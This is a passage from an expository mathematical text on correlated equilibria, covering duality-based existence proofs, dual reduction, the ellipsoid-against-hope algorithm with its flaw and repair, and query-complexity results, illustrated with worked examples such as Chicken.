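Adding the last three inequalities gives y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄ ≤ −3, which contradicts y ≥ 0. The multipliers in this sum, (0, 1, 1, 1), are the equilibrium weights we started with, and the coefficients of the y's are the four left sides of the incentive constraints. So this primal point certifies that the dual is infeasible.

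The second inequality is impossible on its own because (Dare, Chicken) is a pure Nash equilibrium. In general, a column of U with no negative entries corresponds to a pure Nash equilibrium. If a game has no pure Nash equilibrium, proving that the inequalities are infeasible requires combining several columns.

For an arbitrary matrix U, the dual may have a solution. An earlier example, with rows (1, −2) and (−2, 1), allowed only x = 0. A proof for all games must therefore use the fact that the entries of U are differences between payoffs.

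### Hart and Schmeidler's proof

Given any y ≥ 0, we can show that y violates some dual constraint by finding a probability distribution x with yUx = 0. The number yUx is an average of the entries of yU, so if those entries were all at most −1, yUx would be too.

We look for x among the *product distributions*, in which the players randomise independently. Consider one player, who uses action i with probability xᵢ, and let vᵢ be the expected payoff of action i against the others' mixed strategies. This player's contribution to yUx is the sum of

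xᵢ yᵢⱼ (vᵢ − vⱼ)

over all pairs of actions i and j. Collecting the terms that contain vᵢ gives it the coefficient

xᵢ(yᵢ₁ + yᵢ₂ + …) − (x₁y₁ᵢ + x₂y₂ᵢ + …).

We can interpret yᵢⱼ as the rate at which the player switches from action i to action j. These rates define a *Markov chain*, a process that moves randomly between actions with probabilities that depend only on the current action. The first part of the coefficient is the flow of probability out of action i, and the second is the flow into it. In a *stationary distribution* the two flows are equal for every action. If the player chooses actions according to such a distribution, every coefficient is zero, so the player's contribution to yUx is zero whatever the payoffs are. When every player does this, yUx = 0, so y cannot solve the dual. Since y was arbitrary, the dual is infeasible, and the game has a correlated equilibrium.

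With two actions and rates of 1 from the first to the second and 3 back, the flows balance when x₁ = 3x₂, which gives (3/4, 1/4). The contribution is then

(3/4)·1·(v₁ − v₂) + (1/4)·3·(v₂ − v₁) = 0.

Suppose the row player in Chicken has these rates, with Dare as the first action, and the column player switches at rate 1 in both directions. Then y = (1, 3, 1, 1), and the column player's stationary distribution is (1/2, 1/2).

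| Profile | Probability | Entry of yU |
|---|---|---|
| **(Dare, Dare)** | 3/8 | −4 |
| **(Dare, Chicken)** | 3/8 | 3 |
| **(Chicken, Dare)** | 1/8 | 7 |
| **(Chicken, Chicken)** | 1/8 | −4 |

The weighted average is (−12 + 9 + 7 − 4)/8 = 0, and y violates the dual constraints of the two profiles with positive entries.

The proof uses the fact that every finite Markov chain has a stationary distribution, which also follows from Gordan's theorem. If no nonzero x ≥ 0 balanced the flows, there would be a number wᵢ for each action such that, for every i, the sum of yᵢⱼ(wⱼ − wᵢ) over all j was positive. But for the action with the largest wᵢ, no term of this sum is positive. Hart and Schmeidler did not mention Markov chains. Viossat (2003), in *Properties of Dual Reduction*, points out that they proved an equivalent lemma with the minimax theorem, so their argument uses duality twice, with one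 use nested inside the other.

The rule that turns y into x doesn't use the payoffs, and Papadimitriou and Roughgarden observe that it is the same for all games with the same numbers of actions. But it gives a different x for each y, and none of these need be an equilibrium. In the table above, for example, both players would do better to chicken out. Because every y fails, Farkas' lemma guarantees a single x that satisfies all the constraints. The next section covers how to find such an x efficiently when there are many players.

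The proof is simpler for *coarse correlated equilibria*, in which players must decide whether to follow the mediator before they hear their recommendation. MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) introduces the proof in this form. Players can deviate only to a fixed action, so each player has one multiplier yⱼ per action j, and no Markov chain is needed. If a player chooses each action with probability proportional to its multiplier, the player's contribution is zero, because the average of v₁, v₂, … under these probabilities is what the player earns. Regret matching, from the previous section, uses the same identity with accumulated regrets in place of the multipliers.

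### The correlator and the deviator

Viossat states the existence proof as a zero-sum game between a correlator and a deviator. The correlator chooses a joint distribution over action profiles. The deviator chooses a plan for each player that replaces every recommendation with an action, possibly at random. The deviator pays the correlator the sum of the players' expected losses when each follows their plan while the others obey their recommendations.

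The deviator can keep the payment at 0 by leaving every recommendation unchanged. A distribution guarantees the correlator at least 0 exactly when it is a correlated equilibrium, since the deviator can choose plans that change only one player's recommendations. So a correlated equilibrium exists exactly when the value of this game is 0.

The correlator can always get 0 against known plans. It draws each player's recommendation independently from a stationary distribution of that player's plan, meaning a distribution that the plan leaves unchanged. A player who follows the plan then plays each action with the same probability as one who obeys. The opponents' actions are independent of the player's in both cases, so the expected payoff is the same. By the minimax theorem, a single distribution guarantees the correlator at least 0 against all plans.

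In Hart and Schmeidler's version, the deviator chooses only a player, a recommendation and a replacement. The correlator's payoff matrix is then essentially the transpose of U. Viossat shows that one game has a nonnegative value exactly when the other does.

### The dual as an arbitrage

Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, independently found a similar proof, starting from the theory of betting. A player who chooses action i over action j shows a willingness to give up the payoffs of j for those of i. Nau and McCardle imagine an outside observer who acts on this willingness by setting a stake yᵢⱼ for each such exchange. If the player uses i, the observer pays them yᵢⱼ times the difference between what i earned and what j would have earned. If the difference is negative, the player pays the observer.

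The entries of yU are the players' total receipts in each profile. A solution of the dual would be a set of stakes with which the observer collected at least 1 from the group however they played. Such a sure profit is an *arbitrage*, like the portfolios in Stiemke's theorem. It is impossible because players who know the stakes in advance can randomise according to the stationary distributions, so that each expects to break even.

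The observer may still be able to profit in some outcomes without risking a loss in any other. Nau and McCardle call an outcome *jointly coherent* if no choice of stakes lets the observer profit in that outcome without risking a loss in another. By a variant of Farkas' lemma, an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when some correlated equilibrium gives it positive probability.

They apply this to a game by Douglas Bernheim:

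| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **M** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **B** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Eliminating actions that are never a best reply does not help here, because T is the best reply to R, R to B, B to L, and L to T. Let the observer set a stake of 1 on every exchange in which a player uses T, B, L or R. At (T, L) the row player pays 5 + 7 = 12 and the column player receives 2 + 7 = 9, so the observer keeps 3. The observer also gains 3 in the other three corners, 1 when exactly one player uses a middle action, and 0 at (M, C). The only correlated equilibrium is therefore (M, C) with certainty.

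Nau and McCardle use the result to support Aumann's view that correlated equilibrium expresses what rational players should do. Aumann had assumed that the players share a common prior. For Nau and McCardle, the players only need to avoid arbitrage as a group, which implies that they act as if they shared one. Their betting argument assumes that players value money linearly, or that everyone knows the players' utilities.

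### Dual reduction

Weakening the dual constraints from yU ≤ −1 to yU ≤ 0 makes them feasible, since y = 0 is a solution. Roger Myerson's *Dual Reduction and Elementary Games* (1995) introduced *dual reduction*, which uses nonzero solutions to simplify a game. As before, y gives each player a Markov chain. The player's new actions are the chain's basic stationary distributions, one for each minimal set of actions that the chain never leaves once it enters.

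In Bernheim's game, the observer's stakes satisfy yU ≤ 0. As switching rates, they lead each player away from the outer actions and never back, so only M and C remain. In other games, the reduction merges actions. For the running zero-sum game, with rows (3, −1) and (−2, 1), take these rates:

- row player: 4 from row 1 to row 2, and 3 back
- column player: 5 from column 1 to column 2, and 2 back

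Every entry of yU is then 0. The stationary distributions, (3/7, 4/7) and (2/7, 5/7), are the optimal strategies, and the reduced game has a single entry, 1/7. Viossat proves that every zero-sum game reduces to a single profile in this way if y has as many positive entries as possible.

Every equilibrium of the reduced game, Nash or correlated, is also an equilibrium of the original. When the other players use stationary distributions, their contributions to yU cancel, so the condition yU ≤ 0 means that following the chain never lowers the remaining player's expected payoff. If that player had a profitable deviation in the original game, the chain would lead from it to a stationary distribution that is at least as profitable. That distribution is available in the reduced game, so the player would have a profitable deviation there too.

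Repeated reduction ends in an *elementary* game, where some correlated equilibrium gives every profile positive probability and satisfies every incentive constraint strictly. Chicken is already elementary, since giving mutual daring probability 1/10 and each other profile 3/10 makes the left side of every constraint either 1/10 or 3/10. Myerson's *Dual Reduction of Bayesian Games* extends the method to games in which players have private information.

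Viossat doubts that dual reduction is a good way to choose among equilibria, because it lacks a clear motivation and some games can be reduced in several ways. In one of his examples, the column player has an outside option that is exactly as good as mixing two other actions equally. Reduction removes this option, although the player chooses it with probability 1/3 in a Nash equilibrium. He is more confident that the method is useful for studying the geometry of the set of correlated equilibria.

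### Why the method does not find Nash equilibria

For Chicken, a correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it also satisfies

x₁x₄ = x₂x₃,

which makes the two players' actions independent. This equation isn't linear, and averaging destroys it. The profiles (Dare, Chicken) and (Chicken, Dare) are both Nash equilibria, but their average is the traffic light, for which x₁x₄ = 0 and x₂x₃ = 1/4. Hart and Schmeidler's proof does use product distributions, but it finds one for each y, and the step that combines them into a single x takes averages. A product distribution that worked for every y at once would be a Nash equilibrium.

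Two-player zero-sum games are an exception. Let w be the row player's expected payoff in a correlated equilibrium, and let p and q be the frequencies with which the mediator recommends each row and each column. The row player can't gain by ignoring the mediator and always using one row, so no entry of Aq exceeds w. By the same argument for the column player, no entry of pA is below w. So p and q are optimal strategies, even though the mediator's draws may be correlated. In Chicken, the recommendation frequencies need not form an equilibrium when the players act independently. In the correlated equilibrium that earns 5.25 each, each player chickens out with probability 3/4, but against an independent opponent who chickens out that often, daring earns 5.25 and chickening out earns only 5.

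With three or more players, a Nash equilibrium may also require irrational probabilities. *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm* (Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2014) gives an example in which three players each choose 0 or 1. Each receives the sum of the three numbers, or nothing if all three choose 1. If each player chooses 1 with probability r, choosing 0 earns 2r on average and choosing 1 earns 1 + 2r − 3r², so a player is indifferent when 3r² = 1, or r = 1/√3.

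This game also has Nash equilibria with rational probabilities, such as two players choosing 1 and the third choosing 0, but some games have none. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (Becker, Fries et al., 2025) cites three-player games with whole-number payoffs whose only Nash equilibrium has irrational probabilities, and four-player games whose only equilibrium has probabilities that cannot be written even with roots.

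Gordan's theorem and Farkas' lemma hold over the rational numbers, so the proof above shows that every game with rational payoffs has a rational correlated equilibrium. The same kind of proof cannot establish Nash's theorem, because some games with rational payoffs, such as the examples above, have no rational Nash equilibrium.

For two players with rational payoffs, the difficulty is finding which actions a Nash equilibrium uses. Once we know them, finding the probabilities is a linear problem with a rational solution. Computing a Nash equilibrium is *PPAD-complete*, even for two players. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist because a path in a directed graph that has one end must have another. The graph can be exponentially large, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD-complete problems. Farina and Pipis note that with many players, even approximating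 a Nash equilibrium to within some fixed error is PPAD-complete.

Linear duality can also fail for correlated equilibria that must take a restricted form. In a *Markov game*, the players' actions affect both their payoffs and which state the game moves to next. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) proves that computing an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete if the mediator's recommendations can depend only on the current state. This holds even when there are two players with two actions each and only one of them influences the state.

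Extending Hart and Schmeidler's argument to these games is difficult, although it looks promising because only one player's actions affect the transitions. The resulting zero-sum problem has constraints that link the states, and some of its apparent solutions are not equilibria of the original game. If the mediator may draw a random number at the start and use it throughout, learning algorithms efficiently find a coarse correlated equilibrium.

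## Computing a correlated equilibrium from an infeasible dual

Hart and Schmeidler's argument proves that a correlated equilibrium exists but does not construct one. For a small game, any linear programming solver will find one, but with many players the program is too large to write down. If 50 players have two actions each, the primal has one unknown for each of the 2⁵⁰ action profiles, or about 10¹⁵. The dual, yU ≤ −1 with y ≥ 0, has only 100 unknowns, one for each switch a player could make from one action to another, but it has about 10¹⁵ constraints. In general, n players with m actions each have mⁿ profiles and nm(m − 1) possible switches.

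A full table of payoffs would be just as long, so Papadimitriou and Roughgarden studied games with a shorter description. They made two assumptions:

- *Polynomial type*: the number of players and the number of actions are at most polynomial in the length of the description.
- *Polynomial expectation*: a polynomial-time algorithm can compute each player's expected payoff when all players randomise independently.

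The second assumption doesn't hold automatically, because an expected payoff is a sum over all mⁿ profiles. Most games with a short description have some structure that makes this sum easier to compute. In a *graphical game*, a player's payoff depends only on a few neighbours, so we can ignore everyone else. In a *polymatrix game*, each player plays a two-player game against every other player and adds up the payoffs, so the player's expected payoff is the sum of the expected payoffs from these games.

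*Congestion games* take a little more work. Drivers choose roads, and the delay on a road depends on how many drivers use it. If two other drivers use a road with probabilities 1/2 and 1/4, the number of them on it is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 3/8, 1/2 and 1/8. Adding a driver takes one update of this list, so the list for 49 other drivers takes 49 updates of at most 50 numbers, instead of a sum over 2⁴⁹ combinations. Researchers still use the expectation property to test new classes of games, as in *Polynomial Expectation Property for Max-Polymatrix Games* (2025).

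### The ellipsoid method

Arkadi Nemirovski and Naum Shor independently devised the ellipsoid method in the mid-1970s, according to Todd (2023), in *The ellipsoid method redux*. They wanted to minimise convex functions, and Khachiyan later applied the method to linear programs. To look for a point y that satisfies a list of linear inequalities in N unknowns:

1. Start with a ball large enough to contain a solution if there is one.
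2. Test the centre, and stop if it satisfies every inequality.
3. Otherwise, pick an inequality that the centre violates. All solutions lie on one side of a plane through the centre, so half of the ball can be discarded. Enclose the other half in the smallest possible ellipsoid.
4. Repeat with the new centre, and stop if the volume of the ellipsoid falls below a threshold v.

In two dimensions, half of a disc of radius 1 fits into an ellipse with semi-axes 2/3 and 2/√3, whose area is 77% of the disc's. In higher dimensions, the volume shrinks by a smaller fraction. With N unknowns, each step is guaranteed only to multiply the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(N+1))), so halving it can take 140 steps when N = 100.

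The threshold comes from the size of the coefficients. If the coefficients are whole numbers below a known bound and the set of solutions has any volume, it fills at least a volume v inside the starting ball. So once the ellipsoid is smaller than v, either there are no solutions or they form a flat set with no volume, which a small perturbation handles. The threshold is tiny, but the number of steps depends only on its logarithm and is polynomial.

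The method only needs a *separation oracle*, a procedure that takes a point and either confirms that it is a solution or returns an inequality that the point violates and all solutions satisfy. It can therefore handle 10¹⁵ constraints without going through them all, provided we can find a violated one quickly.

### Running the method on a program with no solution

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden apply the ellipsoid method to the dual, although they know that it has no solution. Hence the algorithm's name, *ellipsoid against hope*. The separation oracle comes from the existence proof. If a query y has a negative entry, the oracle returns the constraint that this entry be nonnegative. Otherwise, it computes a stationary distribution for each player's Markov chain, which gives a product distribution x with yUx = 0. It then returns the *cut*

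yUx ≤ −1.

Any solution of the dual would satisfy this weighted average of its constraints, but the query does not.

Take the running zero-sum game, with rows (3, −1) and (−2, 1). Let y₁ and y₂ be the rates at which the row player switches from row 1 to row 2 and back, and let y₃ and y₄ be the column player's rates from column 1 to column 2 and back. The dual constraints are

- row 1, column 1: 5y₁ − 4y₃ ≤ −1
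- row 1, column 2: −2y₁ + 4y₄ ≤ −1
- row 2, column 1: −5y₂ + 3y₃ ≤ −1
- row 2, column 2: 2y₂ − 3y₄ ≤ −1

For the query y = (1, 1, 1, 1), both players' stationary distributions are (1/2, 1/2), so each profile has weight 1/4. Multiplying the cut by 4 gives 3y₁ − 3y₂ − y₃ + y₄ ≤ −4, whose left side is 0 at the query.

After polynomially many steps the ellipsoid is smaller than the threshold, which only confirms what we already knew. What we want is the record of the run. Let x¹, …, xᴸ be the product distributions from the L cuts. If we keep these cuts and discard the original constraints, we get the *reduced dual*:

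yUxᵏ ≤ −1 for k = 1, …, L, with y ≥ 0.

Its primal has one nonnegative weight αₖ for each stored distribution and requires

U(α₁x¹ + … + α_Lxᴸ) ≥ 0.

This program is small enough to solve directly, and its coefficients are easy to compute. Each coefficient is the probability that a player uses some action, times the difference in expected payoff between that action and another one. If the weights are not all zero, we can scale them to sum to 1, and the mixture of the stored distributions with these weights is a correlated equilibrium.

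The infeasibility of the full dual shows that suitable weights exist on the mⁿ profiles, which we knew from the start. We need suitable weights on the L distributions that we have stored, and these exist exactly when the reduced dual is infeasible too. Otherwise, only all-zero weights satisfy the small primal. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden argued that the reduced dual must be infeasible because the ellipsoid method would make the same queries and cuts on it as on the full dual.

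A mediator can use the resulting equilibrium without listing the probabilities of action profiles. The mediator draws k with probability αₖ and then draws each player's action independently from xᵏ. The players must not learn k, because the individual distributions xᵏ need not be equilibria.

### The flaw in the stopping rule

In a paper that first appeared in 2010, Stein and colleagues found a gap in this argument. The starting ball and the threshold v are valid only for coefficients up to a certain size. The cuts are averages with fractional coefficients, and clearing the fractions can produce far larger whole numbers than any in the original dual. With three players and probabilities rounded to multiples of 1/1,000, for instance, the common denominator can be 10⁹. The run therefore shows only that the reduced dual has very little room for solutions inside the original ball, and there may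 be solutions further out.

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden noticed that the coefficients grow, so they rounded the distributions and ran the method for longer. Stein and colleagues showed that this is not enough. A larger starting ball requires finer rounding, or the cuts may no longer exclude the queries, but finer rounding leads to larger denominators, which require a larger ball. With the standard bounds, no choice of ball and rounding meets both requirements.

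Their counterexample is the three-player game from the previous section, in which players choose 0 or 1 and each receives the sum of the choices, or nothing if all choose 1. The game is symmetric between the players. If the ellipsoid method starts from a ball around the origin, every step is symmetric too, because the centre assigns the same rates to each player, so the players get the same stationary distribution and the cut preserves the symmetry. The algorithm can therefore return only a mixture of product distributions, in each of which all players use the same probabilities. A correlated equilibrium of this form is an *exchangeable equilibrium*.

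Let wₖ be the probability of each single profile in which exactly k players choose 1. An exchangeable equilibrium must satisfy

- no gain from switching 0 to 1: 2w₂ − 2w₁ ≥ w₀
- no gain from switching 1 to 0: w₁ ≥ 2w₃ − 2w₂
- mixture of symmetric products: w₀w₂ ≥ w₁² and w₁w₃ ≥ w₂²

The last two inequalities are equalities for a single product, and they hold for mixtures by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If w₂ were 0, the other probabilities would have to be 0 too, so w₂ is positive. Multiplying the first condition by w₂ and the second by w₁ gives

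2w₂² − 2w₁w₂ ≥ w₀w₂ ≥ w₁² ≥ 2w₁w₃ − 2w₁w₂ ≥ 2w₂² − 2w₁w₂.

The first and last terms are the same, so all the terms are equal. In particular, w₁² + 2w₁w₂ = 2w₂², which gives w₁ = (√3 − 1)w₂. In the only exchangeable equilibrium, each player independently chooses 0 with probability 1 − 1/√3, about 0.4226. The algorithm uses only rational numbers, so it cannot return this equilibrium however long it runs.

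We can also see how the reduced dual stays feasible. Write p* for 1 − 1/√3. Suppose a cut comes from the product in which everyone chooses 0 with probability p. Give each player the rate (1 − p*)θ from 0 to 1 and p*θ from 1 to 0. The cut then becomes

3θ(3p² − 6p + 2)(p − p*) ≤ −1.

The first bracket is positive when p is between 0 and p* and negative when p is between p* and 1, so the two brackets have opposite signs unless p = p*. Any rational p therefore allows a solution if θ is large enough. θ must be at least 184 for p = 0.4 and at least about 13,700 for p = 0.42. More cuts push the solutions further from the origin, but no finite number of rational cuts removes them all.

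### A repair for approximate equilibria

In an *ε-correlated equilibrium*, no player can gain more than ε on average by departing from the recommendations. In the three-player game, choosing 0 with probability 0.42 comes close to an exact equilibrium, because a player who switches every 1 to a 0 gains about 0.0053.

To find such equilibria, Stein and colleagues add the constraint that no entry of y exceeds R = 1/ε. A ball of radius R√N then contains every point that needs checking, whatever the coefficients of the cuts. The threshold still depends on the rounding, but the dependence is no longer circular because the rounding doesn't depend on the threshold.

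Farkas' lemma explains why the result is approximate. Apart from a small perturbation, the run now proves that the cuts and the upper bounds on y have no common solution. The certificate of infeasibility has weights αₖ for the cuts, scaled to sum to 1, and multipliers βⱼ for the upper bounds. The right sides must add up to less than 0, so

−1 + R(β₁ + … + β_N) < 0,

and the βⱼ sum to less than ε. The mixture with weights αₖ violates the incentive constraint for switch j by at most βⱼ, so no player can gain more than ε. The running time is polynomial in the length of the game's description and in log(1/ε).

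### An exact repair with pure profiles

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden acknowledged the flaw in an addendum. *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, by Albert Jiang and Kevin Leyton-Brown, then repaired the algorithm so that it computes an exact equilibrium. Stein and colleagues withdrew their paper, but Jiang and Leyton-Brown believe its results are correct.

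The repair replaces each product distribution with a single profile. The entries of yU average 0 under the product distribution, so at least one profile has an entry of 0 or more. Searching all mⁿ profiles would take too long, but we can fix the players' actions one at a time. The overall average is a weighted average of the conditional averages for each of the first player's actions, so at least one of these is 0 or more. We fix that action, then do the same for the second player, and so on. Each conditional average reduces to a few expected payoffs, which we assumed we can compute.

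After processing the last player, we have a pure profile whose dual constraint the query violates. The cut is therefore one of the dual's constraints, with coefficients no larger than before, so the usual starting ball and threshold are also valid for the reduced dual.

The run could still miss a flat set of solutions, which has no volume. Tightening the right sides of the cuts slightly, from −1 to −ρ with ρ > 1, fixes this. If the tightened system had a solution, every point in a small cube next to it would satisfy the original cuts, so the original solutions would have positive volume. The run has ruled that out, so the tightened system is infeasible. Its primal has the same constraints as before.

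The running game shows the steps. The ellipsoid method would choose the centres of its ellipsoids as queries, but for illustration any points that satisfy the earlier cuts will do:

| Query y | Row player's mix | Column player's mix | Profile | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | Row 1, column 1 | 5y₁ − 4y₃ ≤ −1 |
| (1, 1, 2, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/3, 2/3) | Row 1, column 2 | −2y₁ + 4y₄ ≤ −1 |
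| (3, 1, 4, 1) | (1/4, 3/4) | (1/5, 4/5) | Row 2, column 1 | −5y₂ + 3y₃ ≤ −1 |
| (3, 3, 4, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/5, 4/5) | Row 2, column 2 | 2y₂ − 3y₄ ≤ −1 |

At the third query, the conditional average is −9/5 for row 1 and 3/5 for row 2, so we fix row 2. The left side of the dual constraint is then 7 for column 1 and −1 for column 2, so we take column 1. After the fourth query, multiplying the cuts by 6, 15, 8 and 20 and adding them gives 0 ≤ −49. The equilibrium therefore has probabilities 6/49, 15/49, 8/49 and 20/49, the product of the optimal strategies (3/7, 4/7) and (2/7, 5/7).

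In the three-player game, fixing the players in order breaks the symmetry. If all the rates are 1, every player's stationary distribution is (1/2, 1/2). The conditional average is −1/4 if the first player chooses 0 and 1/4 if the first player chooses 1, so we fix that player's choice at 1. The second player can then choose 0, with a conditional average of 3/2, and the third must choose 1. The profile (1, 0, 1) is a pure Nash equilibrium, so a single query solves this game, on which the original algorithm failed.

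The equilibrium also has a small *support*, the set of profiles with positive probability. The small primal has one constraint for each possible switch and one that makes the probabilities sum to 1, and a corner of its feasible region has at most that many positive entries. If player i has mᵢ actions, the support has at most

1 + m₁(m₁ − 1) + … + mₙ(mₙ − 1)

profiles. For 50 players with two actions each, that is 101 profiles out of 10¹⁵. Sampling from a short list is simple, and checking it requires only payoffs at pure profiles, not expected payoffs.

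The assumption of polynomial type remains essential. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that computing even approximate correlated equilibria is PPAD-complete for games whose strategy sets are general polytopes.

### The best correlated equilibrium

Anyone choosing an equilibrium will probably want a good one, such as the one with the highest total payoff. If the game is given as a full table, finding that equilibrium means solving a linear program of the same size as before. For games with a short description, finding it is often *NP-hard*, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP.

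The dual shows where the method breaks down. Let t(s) be the players' total payoff at profile s. Maximising the expected total over correlated equilibria gives the dual a further unknown z, which we minimise, and changes the constraint for each profile s to

(yU)ₛ ≤ z − t(s).

Previously every right side was −1, so averaging the constraints over a distribution x with yUx = 0 always gave the false inequality 0 ≤ −1. Now the right sides can be positive or negative, so the averaged inequality may hold. Even for y = 0, the oracle must determine whether any of the mⁿ profiles has a total payoff above z.

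Papadimitriou and Roughgarden use a graphical game to show how hard it can be to find the best equilibrium. They build the game from a logical formula made of clauses, each satisfied if at least one of three conditions such as "A is true" or "B is false" holds. One player for each variable chooses true or false and always receives 0. One player for each clause picks a variable in it and receives 1 if that variable's value satisfies the clause, and 0 otherwise. Finding some equilibrium is trivial, because we can fix the variables' values arbitrarily and let each clause player pick the best variable available. But the best equilibrium gives every clause player 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and deciding whether it is satisfiable is a standard NP-hard problem.

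The problem is also NP-hard for polymatrix, congestion and scheduling games, among others. It is tractable for *anonymous games*, in which players care only how many others choose each action, and for graphical games whose networks are close enough to trees. In an anonymous game with 50 players and two actions, the number of players who choose the first action has only 51 possible values. Jiang and Leyton-Brown give a more general sufficient condition for tractability in *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games*. When no such condition holds, one can steer the exact algorithm towards cuts from profiles with high total payoffs, but this is a heuristic.

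### What access to expected payoffs is worth

Babichenko and Barman (2013) prove in *Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibrium* that a deterministic algorithm that can look up payoffs only at pure profiles needs at least 2ⁿ/(n² + 1) queries in the worst case to find an exact correlated equilibrium of an n-player game, even if each player has only two actions. For 50 players this is about 450 billion queries. Checking a proposed equilibrium of such a 50-player game takes at most 10,100 queries if its support has 101 profiles.

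The proof uses an adversary who chooses the payoffs as the algorithm queries them. For each profile, it considers the total that the players gain by staying instead of switching. Each switch is a gain in one direction and an equal loss in the other, so these totals add up to 0 over all profiles. In a correlated equilibrium, the average total must be at least 0. The adversary makes the total −1 at every queried profile, so a distribution on those profiles alone fails. If the algorithm puts a little probability on unqueried profiles, the adversary places the one large positive total at a profile with almost no probability. If the algorithm puts a lot of probability on unqueried profiles, the adversary can choose their payoffs so that some player wants to deviate.

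Finding a profile with a positive sum is essentially the task of the exact algorithm's oracle when all the rates are 1. With expected payoffs, the oracle finds a suitable profile by fixing one player's action at a time. Polynomially many expected-payoff queries are enough because each one can combine the payoffs of all 2ⁿ profiles.

Hart and Nisan (2013), in *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*, examined whether the difficulty comes from exactness or from the lack of randomness. With two actions per player and a fixed ε, the number of pure-profile queries grows as follows:

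| | Randomised algorithm | Deterministic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Approximate equilibrium** | At most about n log n | Exponential in n |
| **Exact equilibrium** | Exponential in n | Exponential in n |

So an efficient algorithm must be randomised and can compute only an approximate equilibrium. The deterministic bound for approximate equilibria holds even if all payoffs are 0 or 1 and ε is 1/2. The randomised bound for exact equilibria counts the size of the support as part of the complexity, and its proof uses payoffs that grow exponentially with n. Hart and Nisan left open whether this bound holds for small payoffs.

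The efficient case in the table uses learning algorithms based on regret. With m actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, these need an expected

32nm ln(2nm)/ε²

queries at most. For 50 players with two actions each, this is 1.7 million for ε = 0.1 and 170 million for ε = 0.01, and every further digit of accuracy multiplies it by 100. The time for the approximate ellipsoid algorithm is polynomial in log(1/ε), and thus in the number of digits. Farina and Pipis reserve the term "polynomial-time" for algorithms with this kind of dependence and for exact ones. Running a learning algorithm until its answer can be rounded to an exact equilibrium does not close the gap, because Hart and Nisan's bounds imply that this would require exponentially high precision.

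The ellipsoid method has an advantage only at high accuracy or with very many players. For 50 players with two actions each and whole-number payoffs up to 10, Jiang and Leyton-Brown prove a bound of about 5 × 10¹⁵ steps for their exact algorithm, which is more than the number of profiles. For 100 players the bound is about 3 × 10¹⁷, compared with 10³⁰ profiles. They point out that the bound can be improved. But when Todd tested improved versions of the ellipsoid method on systems of inequalities, the number of steps still grew roughly as the 1.7th power of the dimension, and he called the results "not encouraging". For an answer accurate to one or two digits, a learning algorithm is the better choice.

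## Sequential games, convex games and fixed points

The exact algorithm of the previous section assumes that each player has few actions. In a game tree, each action is a complete plan, and the player in the earlier 52-card betting game has 2⁵² of them. The dual would need one unknown for each switch from one plan to another, about 2 × 10³¹ in all, so even writing down a single query would take too long.

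### Recommendations one at a time

In a game tree, the mediator can give each player a complete plan before play begins. If no player ever wants to deviate from their plan, the distribution from which the plans are drawn is a *normal-form correlated equilibrium*. In 2008, Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges proposed a weaker concept, the *extensive-form correlated equilibrium*, in which players receive each recommendation only when they reach the decision it concerns.

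*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives a small game in which extensive-form and normal-form correlated equilibria differ. The row player either stops and earns 5/4 or goes on. If she goes on, both players then choose B or S at the same time. They earn (2, 1) if both choose B, (1, 2) if both choose S, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the mediator always recommends going on, and then picks both-B or both-S with equal probability. A row player who hears only "go on" expects 3/2, which is more than 5/4, so she goes on. A row player who has seen the whole plan stops whenever it contains S, because she would earn only 1 by following it. The distribution is therefore an extensive-form correlated equilibrium but not a normal-form one.

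The gradual version has far fewer deviations to rule out. In each one, a player follows the recommendations until a particular one arrives at a particular decision (the *trigger*), then plays a continuation of their own. The mediator stops advising a player who deviates, so the continuation can't depend on later recommendations. Sequence-form weights describe the continuation with a few numbers per trigger. Wan Huang and von Stengel adapted the ellipsoid against hope to these deviations in 2008 and obtained an exact equilibrium in polynomial time. Farina and Pipis call the algorithm "rather involved", since it relies heavily on the combinatorial structure of triggers and continuations.

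### Equilibria relative to a set of deviations

A more general approach treats a deviation as a function f that turns the recommended strategy into another one. For each player, fix a set Φ of such functions. A distribution over profiles is a *Φ-equilibrium* if no player can raise their expected payoff by applying a function from their set while the others obey. Enlarging Φ makes the requirement stricter:

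- If Φ contains only constant functions, which ignore the recommendation, the result is a coarse correlated equilibrium.
- Trigger deviations give the extensive-form correlated equilibrium.
- Linear functions of the sequence-form weights give the *linear correlated equilibrium*.
- All functions together give the normal-form correlated equilibrium.

In the stopping game, the row player's strategy amounts to three weights, on stopping, B and S. Stopping whenever the plan is to play S moves the weight on S to stopping and leaves the weight on B unchanged. This is a linear operation, so the mediator's distribution is not a linear correlated equilibrium either.

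A linear correlated equilibrium may not be a normal-form correlated equilibrium, because some profitable deviations are not linear. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the choices match and loses 1 otherwise. Before choosing, the row player sees a high or low card that has no effect on the payoffs. The mediator draws two fair bits a and b, tells the row player to play a with a high card and b with a low one, and tells the column player to play 1 exactly when a and b differ. Neither bit is correlated with the column player's choice, so no weighted sum of the two is either. Linear deviations therefore gain nothing, and the distribution is a linear correlated equilibrium. But a row player who compares the two bits knows the column player's choice and can win every time instead of half the time.

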